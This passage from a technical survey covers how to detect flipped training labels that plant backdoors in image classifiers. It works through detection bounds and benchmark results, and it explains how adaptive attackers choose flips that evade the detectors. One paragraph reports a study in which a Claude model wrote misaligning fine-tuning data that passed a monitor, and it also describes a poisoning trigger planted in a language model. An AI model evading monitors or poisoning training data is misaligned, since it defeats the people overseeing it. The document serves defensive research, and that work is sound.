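In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) proved exactly how much a high AUROC, such as 0.96, guarantees about which examples end up in a subset. They studied how to choose examples to keep for training, but their theorem applies to any group taken from the top of a ranking, including the labels that a defender deletes.

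Suppose a dataset has F wrong labels and R right ones, the defender deletes the M most suspicious examples, and x wrong labels survive. The deleted group then contains F − x wrong labels and M − F + x right ones. Each of these right labels ranks as more suspicious than each surviving wrong label, so at least x(M − F + x) pairs are in the wrong order. The AUROC, A, is the share of all F × R pairs in the right order. Therefore

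x(M − F + x) ≤ (1 − A)FR,

and solving for x gives

x ≤ ½[√((M − F)² + 4(1 − A)FR) − (M − F)].

With 1,500 flips in 50,000 labels and an AUROC of 0.96, the right-hand side of the first inequality is 0.04 × 1,500 × 48,500 = 2,910,000. If the defender deletes 5,000 examples, x can be as large as 694, so 46% of the flips may survive. A ranking that reaches this limit has 806 wrong labels at the top, followed by 4,194 right ones, the other 694 wrong ones, and then everything else. Because this ranking is possible, no one can derive a better bound from the AUROC alone.

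| Examples deleted | Most flips that can survive, AUROC 0.96 | Most flips that can survive, AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | all 1,500 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 694 | 197 |
| 10,000 | 330 | 85 |
| 20,000 | 156 | 39 |

In the top row, the AUROC is 0.96, yet a defender who deletes exactly as many examples as there are flips might not delete a single flip. In that case, deleting 1,500 examples at random would do better. Horváth and colleagues show that a high enough AUROC rules this out. If the defender deletes a share α of the data, an AUROC of at least 1 − α(1 − α) guarantees that the deleted group contains at least its proportional share of wrong labels, whatever ρ is. That threshold is 0.91 for deleting 10% and 0.971 for deleting 3%.

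Most rankings leave fewer flips in the data than the worst case. If the scores of right and wrong labels followed two bell curves of equal width, deleting 5,000 examples using a ranking with an AUROC of 0.96 would leave about 220 of the 1,500 flips. An attacker can push the result towards the worst case by making some flips obvious, which keeps the AUROC high, and hiding the rest where right labels look more suspicious than the flips do. FLIP can plant a backdoor with 500 flips, although 694 flips that survive a filter might not work together as well as 500 chosen for the purpose.

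The theorem makes no assumption about how the flips arose, so it covers adversarial ones. The defender needs ρ to turn the bound into a number of surviving flips. The defender also needs the AUROC, which is harder to get because calculating it requires knowing which labels are wrong. Horváth and colleagues estimate it by training three small networks briefly and treating a label as wrong if every network gives it a probability below one half. On CIFAR-10 with 25% wrong labels, 88% of the labels this rule flagged were wrong, and it flagged 80% of the wrong labels. But the estimated AUROC of one network's loss was 0.977, while the true value was 0.929. In the example with 5,000 deletions, using the estimate instead of the true value would lower the calculated worst case from 1,118 surviving flips to 426. The estimate is too high because the rule misses wrong labels that at least one network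 gives a probability of one half or more, and those are the flips a careful attacker would choose.

### Disagreement between independently trained models

Some results go further and guarantee that a procedure separates wrong labels from right ones. The theorem on confident learning in the previous section does this, but it assumes that flips depend only on the true class. Horváth and colleagues prove another such guarantee in the same paper, based on a different property of wrong labels.

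A high loss can mean that a label is wrong or that an image is hard. Horváth and colleagues distinguish the two by training K small models from different random starting points. A wrong label tends to have a high loss in every model, while a right label near the boundary between two classes is hard for some models and easy for others. Each model ranks all the examples by loss, and dividing by the number of examples gives ranks between 0 and 1, with 1 for the hardest. The defender then keeps the examples whose ranks vary most across the models. An alternative score uses only the mean rank m and keeps the examples with the largest m(1 − m), which is highest for examples of middling difficulty. Here are three invented examples:

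| Example | Ranks in three models | Variance | m(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Right label, near a boundary | 0.90, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Right label, easy image | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

Both scores are as low for the easy image as for the wrong label. The method therefore selects examples to keep instead of picking out the wrong labels, and it suits a defender who can do without most of the data. Horváth and colleagues kept a quarter of the data.

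The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that all but a small remainder of the wrong labels rank among the hardest few per cent of examples in nearly every model. The second is that enough right labels near the boundary to fill the kept set have ranks with a variance of at least some value v. With enough models, the kept set then almost certainly contains no wrong labels, except possibly some from the remainder.

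"Enough" is the difficulty. The measured variances can differ from their long-run values by up to

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2K)),

where N is the number of examples and δ the permitted chance of failure, and v has to be more than twice this margin. For 50,000 examples, δ = 5% and three models, the margin is 1.56. Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the theorem guarantees nothing for three models. Even with v at that maximum and wrong labels that never vary, the defender would need about 470 models. With v = 0.06, as in the table, it takes more than 8,000.

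In experiments, three models still did well. When the 25% of CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients had wrong labels, the quarter of the data selected by variance had 7.2% wrong labels, and the quarter selected by m(1 − m) had 3.6%. Selecting the examples with the highest average loss, as some methods for speeding up training do, gave a subset with 87% wrong labels.

The defender doesn't need to know ρ for this method, only that it is below one half. The attacker may choose the flips after studying the data, but has to fix them before the defender trains the models. The flips must also be hard for nearly all of those models. The dachshund attack violates this last condition, because it makes the honest labels the ones that are hard for every model. A histogram of the variances can show that the models are too similar or have already memorised the labels, but it can't confirm the assumption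 about wrong labels, because the defender doesn't know which labels are wrong.

### Finding corrupted responses in linear regression

The most complete identification theorems concern linear regression, where the "label" is a number. Zhang, Zhu and Loh (2020), in *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression*, give the example of a company that predicts film ratings while a competitor pays users to submit false ones. Their model is

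yᵢ = xᵢ·β + γᵢ + noise,

where xᵢ lists the p features of film i, β is the true set of weights, and γᵢ is the amount by which an attacker changed the rating yᵢ. For an honest rating, γᵢ is zero. The defender also has a small trusted pool of ratings from an expert.

The method chooses β and all the γᵢ together to minimise the squared errors on both pools plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the |γᵢ|. The penalty keeps each correction γᵢ at exactly zero unless the prediction misses yᵢ by more than a set amount. The defender flags the ratings with nonzero corrections.

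Zhang and colleagues prove that every flagged rating is corrupted if λ is large enough and two conditions hold. One requires that the data determine the corrections uniquely. The other, *mutual incoherence*, limits how much corrupted examples influence the fit. Suppose each example lies along a single direction in feature space, and a corrupted example has length c, an honest one c′ and a trusted one c″. Mutual incoherence then requires c < c′ + c″²/c′. If c′ is 1, a corrupted example must be shorter than 1 without trusted data, but can have any length below 2 with a trusted example of length 1.

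The method finds every corrupted rating, with no false alarms, if each change is also large enough compared with the noise. Among 50,000 honest responses, the largest random error should be up to about 4.8 times the noise level σ, and smaller changes are hard to tell from such errors. Flipping a class label coded as −1 or +1 changes it by 2, so σ would have to be below about 0.4. Labels coded this way rarely follow a linear model with well-behaved noise, which is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to classification.

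The right λ depends on the noise level, and the defender can't safely choose it by cross-validation because the held-out data may be corrupted too. Zhang and colleagues start with a λ so large that the method flags nothing, then halve it until the largest remaining error is in proportion to the median one. They prove that this finds exactly the corrupted responses with high probability if the conditions above hold, fewer than half the responses are corrupted, no change is too large, and the number of examples grows at least as fast as p². The defender needs an upper bound on ρ but not its exact value.

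Mutual incoherence depends on which responses are corrupted, so the defender can't check it. Zhang and colleagues could check it because they had planted the errors. The condition held with up to about 15% of responses corrupted on simulated data with 15 features, and up to 20–25% on power-plant data with four. On a song dataset with 90 features, it was close to failing at about 5%.

Other methods set a limit on the errors directly. *Hard thresholding* repeatedly fits the weights and cancels the influence of responses with large errors, and *least trimmed squares* fits only the examples with the smallest errors. Zhang and colleagues compared these with their own method on 2,000 simulated examples, 200 of them corrupted. All of them ranked random corruptions almost perfectly. When the attacker instead moved all 200 responses onto a different plane, making them consistent with one another,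 hard thresholding did slightly worse than the other two, and ordinary least squares did worst.

A further theorem assumes noiseless data and covers an attacker who knows the defender's method and which examples are trusted, and who may change up to t responses by any amount. Suppose the true rule is y = x, the inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the attacker changes the last response from 10 to 20. The rule y = 2x fits the changed response exactly and needs a correction of 1 for each of the other three, for a total of 3. The true rule needs a correction of 10. The method therefore picks the wrong rule and flags the three correct responses. If the expert supplies the true response for the input 10, y = 2x is no longer possible and the attack fails.

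In general, the attacker can't win if, for every rival rule that agrees with the true one on the trusted examples, the t largest differences between the two rules' predictions add up to less than all the other differences combined. Like the two-worlds argument, this condition identifies the rival rules that an attacker could imitate, but it also identifies the expert answers that would exclude them. Unlike mutual incoherence, it depends only on the inputs, the choice of trusted examples and t, so the defender can check it before seeing any expert answers. Zhang and colleagues formulate the search for the best examples to send to the expert as an integer program, which can become very slow to solve on large datasets.

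### Limiting the average share of mistakes

A defender may accept some mistakes as long as there is a limit on their share. Wang, Fu and Sun (2023), in *Knockoffs-SPR*, apply the regression idea to images. They use a network's internal features as inputs and represent each label as a list with a 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. Their basic method can find all the wrong labels under conditions like those above, but they point out that nobody can check the conditions without knowing which labels are wrong. They therefore add a procedure that limits the *false-selection rate*, the expected share of wrong labels among the examples the method keeps:

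1. Split the data in half. On one half, discard the most suspicious examples and fit the regression weights.
2. For each example in the other half, find the largest penalty at which its label would still need a correction. Call this Z. A high Z means that the label fits badly.
3. Replace the label with a different one chosen at random, and compute the same quantity, Z′.
4. Discard the example if its given label fits worse than the random one. Keep it if the given label fits better and Z is at most a cut-off T.
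5. Repeat with the halves exchanged.

The discarded examples show how many errors remain. If a label is wrong and its random replacement is wrong too, either is equally likely to fit worse. Wrong labels with low Z should therefore fall into the kept and discarded groups in roughly equal numbers. For C classes and a target rate q, the procedure takes the largest T for which

(1 + discarded examples with Z ≤ T) / (kept examples) ≤ q(C − 2)/(2C).

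With ten classes and q = 5%, the right-hand side is 2%, so a kept set of 10,000 allows up to 199 discarded examples with Z below the cut-off. Wang and colleagues prove that the false-selection rate is then at most q. The defender doesn't need to know ρ. With two classes, the right-hand side is zero, and the alternative formula contains a probability the defender doesn't know.

The weak point is the assumption that when both labels are wrong, either is equally likely to fit better. Wang and colleagues note that this may fail when the network has learned the pattern behind the errors, which is what a systematic attacker aims for. If thousands of dogs are labelled "cat", then "cat" will fit a mislabelled dog better than a random label such as "ship", and the procedure will keep the example. In practice they use the network's most confident alternative as the replacement, which would often be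 "dog" in this case. But the defender still cannot confirm that the assumption holds.

A limit of 5% is also of little use against a small attack, because at ρ = 3% a defender could meet the limit by keeping the whole dataset. The published procedure starts at q = 2% and raises q until it can keep some examples. At q = 2%, a kept set of 45,000 may contain 900 wrong labels on average. If q reaches 50% and the procedure still cannot keep any examples, it keeps the more plausible half of the data, with no guarantee.

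With trusted data, the defender can limit the opposite mistake, flagging correct labels. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that existing methods mostly limit the average share of correct labels among those flagged, taken over repeated samples, and develops bounds on the share itself. To keep the average at or below a chosen level q, the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can use the conformal p-values introduced earlier. A suspect label's p-value is roughly the share of trusted examples that look at least as suspicious. The procedure flags the labels with the k smallest of m p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m.

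Rare errors take more trusted data to flag, because with n trusted examples no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). To flag 1,500 of 50,000 labels with false alarms making up at most 10% of the flags on average, the defender needs at least 333 trusted examples. To flag 50, they need at least 9,999. The limit on false alarms holds only if the correctly labeled examples in the suspect set come from the same source as the trusted ones and the scoring model wasn't trained on either set. The defender doesn't have to know ρ, and when ρ is small, an attacker's choice of flips hardly affects the limit, because it concerns only correct labels. The test can still miss any number of flips.

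### The cost to rare groups

False alarms are not spread evenly across classes. Suppose a rare breed accounts for 500 of the 50,000 photographs and the detector wrongly flags 40% of them. Deleting the flagged labels removes 200 of the 500, but those 200 are less than a tenth of the roughly 2,400 false alarms, so the overall false-alarm rate of 5% does not reveal the problem.

Filtering made class sizes more unequal in most of George and colleagues' datasets. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, attribute this to models that are underconfident about rare classes and overconfident about common ones. In one test, they labelled text messages with keyword rules and scored them by area under the margin. About 90% of the messages were legitimate, but the five most suspicious were all labelled "spam". Three of them were spam, so deleting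 the five would have removed correctly labelled examples of the class a spam filter is meant to catch.

Their remedy is *calibration*, which uses held-out examples to adjust a model's probabilities so that labels given a probability of, say, 70% are right about 70% of the time. After calibration, the two most suspicious messages were spam that the rules had labelled legitimate. Across 19 datasets, uncalibrated detectors deleted examples of minority classes faster than other examples, while calibrated ones deleted both at about the same rate. A few dozen held-out examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. Calibrating on clean labels worked best, but calibrating on noisy ones was not significantly worse than not calibrating.

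Calibration by class can't protect a rare breed within the class "dog", because it depends only on the class and the model's confidence. *LEMoN* (2024), which introduces a detector for mislabelled images and captions, warns that such tools may flag rare concepts, dialect phrases and images from minority groups. It recommends using the tools to find candidates for expert review instead of deleting examples automatically.

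An attacker can exploit automatic deletion to complete an attack. After the dachshund attack, deleting the correct labels that now look wrong would leave every remaining dachshund labeled "cat".

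## Checking a cleaned dataset by retraining and by attacking the detector

The direct way to check whether a cleaned dataset is safe to train on is to train a new model on it, show the model inputs with the trigger and measure the attack success rate. The share of wrong labels that the detector found doesn't show whether the attack will still work, because the missed flips may be enough. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, but researchers who plant the attack themselves can use it to judge a detector. Dey and Islam did this for several detectors, using FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, with 1,500 flipped labels among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

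### The same check in four feature spaces

Dey and Islam treat a detector, which they call an audit, as a combination of three choices. The *feature space* represents each image as a list of numbers, the *statistic* computes a suspicion score from those numbers and the labels, and the *removal rule* determines which images to delete. They varied these choices one at a time.

Their neighbour statistic is the one from the first section, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that carry a different label, here with 20 neighbours. Their prototype statistic compares the image with whole classes instead. It averages the features of all images with the same label to get one prototype per class. Let f be the image's features, μ_c the prototype of class c and y the image's given label, with all feature lists scaled to length one. The score is

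p = max_c (f·μ_c) − f·μ_y.

Suppose an image of a dog is labelled "cat", and of its 20 nearest neighbours, 17 are labelled "dog" and three "cat". The neighbour score is 17/20, or 0.85. If the image's similarity is 0.80 to the dog prototype, 0.62 to the cat prototype and lower for all other classes, the prototype score is 0.80 − 0.62, or 0.18. The prototype score is zero when no class fits better than the given one, which was true of about 92% of the images. Flipped labels distort the prototypes too, because the "cat" average then includes some dogs. The *trimmed* version drops the 20% of each class furthest from its prototype, then recomputes the average.

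Two of the feature spaces came from a small and a large version of DINOv2, a public image network that learned from web images without labels. Dey and Islam did not train it further, so the flipped labels could not affect its features. The third was the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels, and the fourth was the same layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels. No defender would have that last network, but it shows how much of the difficulty comes from the poison.

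For the attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, the neighbour statistic had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, which is close to guessing. The AUROC was 0.967 on the small DINOv2's features and 0.995 on those of the network trained on correct labels. Only the features differed between these tests, since the images, flipped labels and statistic were the same.

The poisoned network does badly because it has learned to reproduce the labels being checked. To output "cat" for a flipped dog, it has to give that image features like those of cats. The dog's nearest neighbours are then mostly images labelled "cat", so its label looks normal. Jha and colleagues had already plotted the features of the flipped images and found that they merged with the target class. The choice of layer doesn't explain the poor result, because the same layer works better for finding wrong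 labels in the network trained on correct labels.

AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a defender deletes only the examples at the top. *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve, gives the top more weight. It is roughly the average precision as the cut-off moves down the ranking to the last wrong label. Random guessing scores about ρ, which is 0.03 here.

| Attack and statistic | Poisoned network | Small DINOv2 | Large DINOv2 | Network with correct labels |
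|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, neighbour | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer, trimmed prototype | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dog to cat, neighbour | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Dog to cat, trimmed prototype | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam conclude that the result depends on the feature space and not on the statistic. The claim about the feature space is well supported, but the claim about the statistic is too strong. On the small DINOv2 features, the trimmed prototype scores about twice as high as the neighbour statistic in the dog-to-cat case. The choice of statistic makes little difference only on the poisoned network's features, where both do badly.

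Ranking images by the poisoned network's loss takes less compute because it needs no second network, but it performs poorly here. To catch 90% of the flips by deleting the images with the highest loss, a defender would also delete 14,382 correctly labelled images for truck-to-deer flips and 29,393 for dog-to-cat flips. The trimmed prototype audit would delete 69 and 2,082 correctly labelled images, respectively.

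### Methods that look for a group within a class

The best-known defences against backdoors use the features of a network trained on the suspect data to look for a group of images that differs from the rest of its class. They don't compare an image with its label.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) take all images with one label, subtract their average features and find the direction in which the features vary most. They score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They then delete the highest-scoring images in each class and retrain the model.

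The method has a guarantee if the poisoned group is far enough from the clean one. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the averages of the two groups are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, some cut-off along the chosen direction misclassifies less than a share ε of each group. The distance must be at least about 11σ for ε = 5% and 5.5σ for ε = 20%. A label attack that makes flipped images merge with the target class reduces this distance.

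The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The published algorithm deletes 1.5 times that number from every class because the defender doesn't know which class contains the poison. With a limit of 1,500 in CIFAR-10, it would delete 2,250 images per class, or 45% of the dataset.

*Activation clustering* instead divides the features of each class into two clusters. Tan and Shokri (2019) point out in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* that the clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. The defender therefore has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. One way is to train a new model without one of the clusters and see how it classifies the images in that cluster.

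SPECTRE refines spectral signatures. According to *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), it makes poisoned images stand out more by using a robust estimate of how the features vary, one that a minority of outliers can't distort much. In the same paper's tests against a different attack, SPECTRE separated poisoned images from clean ones in a dataset of house numbers but not in CIFAR-10.

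Against FLIP, however, SPECTRE works well in at least one setting. Jha and colleagues tested all three defences on the truck-to-deer attack with 1,500 flips and the faint wave as trigger. After retraining, the attack success rate was 86.3% with activation clustering, 79.4% with spectral signatures and 1.7% with SPECTRE. With the corner patches as trigger, the rates were 96.4%, 98.3% and 3.4%. Jha and colleagues advise practitioners to use SPECTRE even on images they have collected themselves.

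So the poisoned network's features contain evidence of the attack that the neighbour statistic can't use. The flipped dogs lie among the cats but share something that real cats lack. Dey and Islam confirmed this by applying activation clustering only to the images labelled "cat". The AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's, where the clustering mostly picked out the wrong images. Frozen features therefore help methods that compare an image with its label but can make methods that search for a hidden group much worse.

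### What the deletions cost and what they leave

Dey and Islam then trained a new ResNet-32 on the images each defence kept. SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. The other rows use the trimmed prototype statistic on the small DINOv2 features. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
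| Truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | prototype | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | prototype | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

For truck to deer, the prototype audit removes the backdoor and restores nearly all the accuracy lost relative to a network trained on correct labels, which reaches 92.6%. For dog to cat, it leaves about a quarter of the attack. Part of that remainder arises because networks sometimes confuse the two animals. Even a network trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, compared with 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

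SPECTRE needs so many deletions because it has to search every class. To catch at least 90% of the truck-to-deer flips, it deletes 8,555 correctly labelled images, and the other two methods that search for groups delete 8,630 and 11,145. For dog to cat, SPECTRE finds only 85% of the flips even after deleting half of each class. If the user specifies "cat" as the target class, SPECTRE finds 83% of the flips and deletes only 1,739 correctly labelled images. This is close to the prototype audit, which finds 90% and deletes 2,082, so most of SPECTRE's disadvantage on this pair comes from having to search every class.

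The removal rule can also make a good detector look bad. SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. When Dey and Islam first deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring examples in the whole dataset, SPECTRE found 23% of the dog-to-cat flips. When they deleted the same number from only the class that contained the flips, it found 80.5%. They discarded the first result and from then on removed an equal share of each class.

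Their own prototype audit has this kind of weakness, because it has no natural cut-off. It takes the number of deletions, 2,981 or 2,728, from the neighbour statistic with a cut-off of one half, then deletes that many images from the top of its own ranking. A fixed limit of 0.5 on the untrimmed version of the prototype audit flagged only 61 images in one attack and three in the other. A defender who wants to repeat the experiment therefore has to run both statistics.

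Using the frozen network takes less computing time than SPECTRE. Passing all 50,000 images through the small DINOv2 took about 8% as long as training the ResNet-32 once, and the scoring took a fraction of a second. With the final retraining, the whole procedure takes as long as about 1.08 training runs. SPECTRE takes two, because the defender first has to train a network on the suspect labels to get its features.

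### When a better score gives a worse model

Most papers rank detectors by AUROC. Dey and Islam tested whether that ranking predicts the safety of the retrained model. They gave five detectors, including confident learning, the same DINOv2 features and used each one to delete 2,728 images from the dog-to-cat dataset.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
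| Neighbour | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour, finer scale | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

Confident learning has a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype audit, but the attack still succeeds 67.3% of the time after retraining on the data it cleaned, compared with 25.7% for the audit. The two safest models come from data cleaned by the two detectors with the lowest AUROC. For an attack that makes the model classify cars as trucks, confident learning again has a higher AUROC and a much lower AUPRC than the audit.

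A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many flipped labels because the defender deletes only 5.5% of the images. AUROC counts every pair of a right and a wrong label equally, so a detector can score well by ranking most of the correct labels near the bottom, which doesn't affect what the defender deletes. Under the bound in the previous section, nearly half of 1,500 flips can survive 5,000 deletions at an AUROC of 0.96.

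AUPRC is the better guide to attack success in this table, as the two detectors with values above 0.6 reduce attack success to less than half of what remains with the others. But the neighbour statistic and confident learning have almost the same AUPRC and differ by 14 points in attack success, so it evidently matters which flips survive as well as how many. Dey and Islam also stress two smaller reversals, in which the finer neighbour scale and the trimmed prototype find more flips but lead to a slightly worse model. These differences are only about three points, and the trimmed prototype audit's results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three training runs, so the reversals could be chance.

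Tuning a detector on its score can also miss the setting that gives the safest retrained model. For the truck-to-deer attack, the neighbour statistic's AUPRC was highest with 200 neighbours, but attack success after retraining was slightly lower with 500 (0.3% instead of 0.7%). This is weaker evidence, because using more neighbours also led to more deletions.

### Attackers who know the detector

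FLIP chooses its flips without considering any defence. Several filters that worked well against such attacks have failed against adaptive attackers, who plan their changes to evade the detector in use. Tan and Shokri trained a backdoored network alongside a second network meant to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones by their features, and penalised the first whenever the second succeeded. After filtering with spectral signatures and retraining, an ordinary attack worked 1.5% of the time, while the adaptive one worked 97.3% of the time. With activation clustering, the rates were 1.9% and 96.2%. Their attacker controlled the training as well as the data, so these figures don't apply to an attacker who can only change labels. Dey and Islam also cite attacks by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) that broke data sanitisation, which filters out suspicious training examples.

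The adaptive attacker in Dey and Islam can change only labels but has the defender's feature network and scoring code. The attacker discards every candidate flip whose suspicion score would exceed a limit τ, then takes the 1,500 that FLIP ranks highest among the rest, or all of them if fewer remain. Flips that are close together lower one another's suspicion scores, so the attacker repeats the selection three times, each time computing the scores with the previous flips in place.

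In the dog-to-cat attack, the prototype audit found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour audit found 58.5% of the same flips, although it had been the weaker of the two against ordinary FLIP. This comparison favours the neighbour audit, since the flips were chosen to evade the other one. It is fairer to compare how many flips could evade each audit. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips that the prototype audit would miss but only five that the neighbour audit would miss. Dey and Islam attribute this difference to the neighbour score being coarse, with only 21 possible values. It may also arise because few dogs have mostly cats for neighbours, while many more are about as similar to the average cat as to the average dog.

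They then retrained on the cleaned data, with each audit deleting 5% of the images:

| Flips chosen to evade | Attack success after the neighbour audit | Attack success after the prototype audit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour audit | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototype audit | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Switching to the audit that the attacker had not prepared for made little difference. The result was slightly worse in the first row, and the two-point improvement in the second is within the variation between training runs. Without any deletions, attack success would have been only four or five points higher, still below 30%, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP. Most of the protection came from forcing the attacker to choose flips that look normal.

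In the second row, the neighbour audit caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype audit 28.4%, yet the resulting models were almost equally vulnerable. Dey and Islam conclude that removal *saturates*, meaning that beyond some point catching more flips no longer reduces attack success. One comparison with three runs per cell is weak evidence for a general rule, but something similar is likely, given how FLIP's strength depends on the number of flips. With the wave trigger, Jha and colleagues found FLIP almost as effective with 1,000 flips as with 1,500, so a detector that caught a third of the flips would barely weaken the attack. However, those 1,000 were the flips that FLIP ranked highest, and the flips left after filtering may be less effective.

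Screening training text has a similar weakness. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would misalign a small model but pass a monitor, and the Claude model succeeded after enough attempts. Testing a suspect batch on its own can also mislead. Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers alone had no effect on a language model's answers, but after they added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger name appeared.

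### Counting the flips that would look normal

The prototype audit removed the truck-to-deer backdoor completely but left a quarter of the dog-to-cat attack. Dey and Islam looked for a way to predict the difference before running any attack. For every dog in the training set, they computed the neighbour score it would have if it were relabelled "cat" and all other labels were correct. If at least half of its neighbours were cats, the flip would look normal. They counted such flips for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and ran the attack on four of them.

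| Attack | Flips that would look normal | AUPRC | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, prototype audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The number of flips predicts whether the audit removes all or only part of the attack, but not how much remains. Between 72 and 265 flips, the remaining attack success hardly changes, although detection becomes steadily harder.

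If the count is zero, the adaptive attacker has no useful labels to flip. When Dey and Islam required every truck-to-deer flip to have a neighbour score of at most 0.9, a very loose limit, attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. At a limit of 0.5, it fell to 0.2%. FLIP can also flip the labels of images from other classes, which the count excludes, but those flips evidently could not plant the backdoor by themselves. For dog-to-cat flips, attack success declined gradually as the limit tightened.

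The prediction rests on only four attacks. Of the 90 pairs, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of them. The three other attacks come from the pairs with the highest counts, so the prediction is untested for pairs with, say, ten normal-looking flips. A defender can't use the count to screen a suspect dataset, because computing it requires the correct labels. The count could help someone who has a trusted dataset of the same kind and wants to know which classes an attacker could confuse without being noticed.

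All of these results come from one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one budget of 3%. The choice of dataset may matter most. DINOv2 wasn't trained on CIFAR-10's labels, but it learned from web images of the same sorts of things, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using its features labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The audit depends on images forming clear groups in that feature space, and medical scans or satellite photographs may not group as clearly. The adaptive attacker chooses which images to flip but accepts the new labels that FLIP assigns, and it doesn't rerun FLIP's search with stealth as a goal. The audits would probably do worse against an attacker that also chose the new labels and reran the search for stealth.

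### Judging a published detector

These questions help to show how much a published result is worth to a defender:

- Did the researchers retrain a model on the cleaned data and attack it? The attack success rate should appear beside the rate for a model trained on correct labels, since 6% is a complete success for dog to cat and a partial failure for truck to deer.
- How much data did the detector delete, and how accurate was the retrained model? Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested defences against attacks that alter images and leave the labels correct. The only rival method that suppressed the backdoors significantly better than theirs deleted so much data that accuracy fell below 50%.
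- What is the false-alarm rate on data that nobody has attacked? The neighbour audit's cut-off of one half flagged about 1,600 correct labels in the truck-to-deer dataset and 1,700 in the dog-to-cat one, or roughly 3% of the correct labels. It would probably flag a similar number in an untouched copy of CIFAR-10, so a defender couldn't take 1,600 flags as a sign of an attack.
- Could a defender have chosen the cut-off? Comparisons at 90% recall need the true labels. For dog to cat, the neighbour audit's own cut-off caught only 67.7% of the flips. An automatic rule based on the shape of the score distribution caught 95.7%, but it flagged 5,917 images, and Dey and Islam did not retrain a model on what was left.
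- If the detector needs trusted data, what happens when some of it is wrong? Han and colleagues cite a study in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than chance.
- Did the researchers attack their own detector, and what could that attacker change? An attacker who controls training is stronger than one who picks labels, and one who only selects from a ready-made list of flips is weaker than one who designs new ones.
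- Do the results hold for several datasets, triggers and pairs of classes, with repeated training runs? A study that tested only truck to deer would have reported that the prototype audit eliminates the backdoor.

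## Training on the suspect labels instead: robust learning and certificates

A defender doesn't always have to find the poisoned labels to get a usable model. *Robust learning* and *certificates* can both work where detection is impossible. Robust learning means training on the suspect labels with a method that limits the damage they can do. A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of labels were changed in any way.

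### An error bound that needs no detector

Suppose the true rule is one of the candidate classifiers and an attacker has flipped a fraction ρ of the labels, choosing them freely. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then has an error of at most about 2ρ, for these reasons:

1. The true rule disagrees with the labels only where the attacker flipped them, which is a fraction ρ.
2. ERM picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements, so its choice also disagrees with at most a fraction ρ.
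3. Wherever the two classifiers give different answers, at least one of them contradicts the label. They therefore differ on at most 2ρ of the training examples.

For new inputs, the bound needs an allowance for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with |H| candidates and m examples, the error is at most

2ρ + √(ln(|H|/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the second term is one percentage point, so at ρ = 3% the error is at most 7%.

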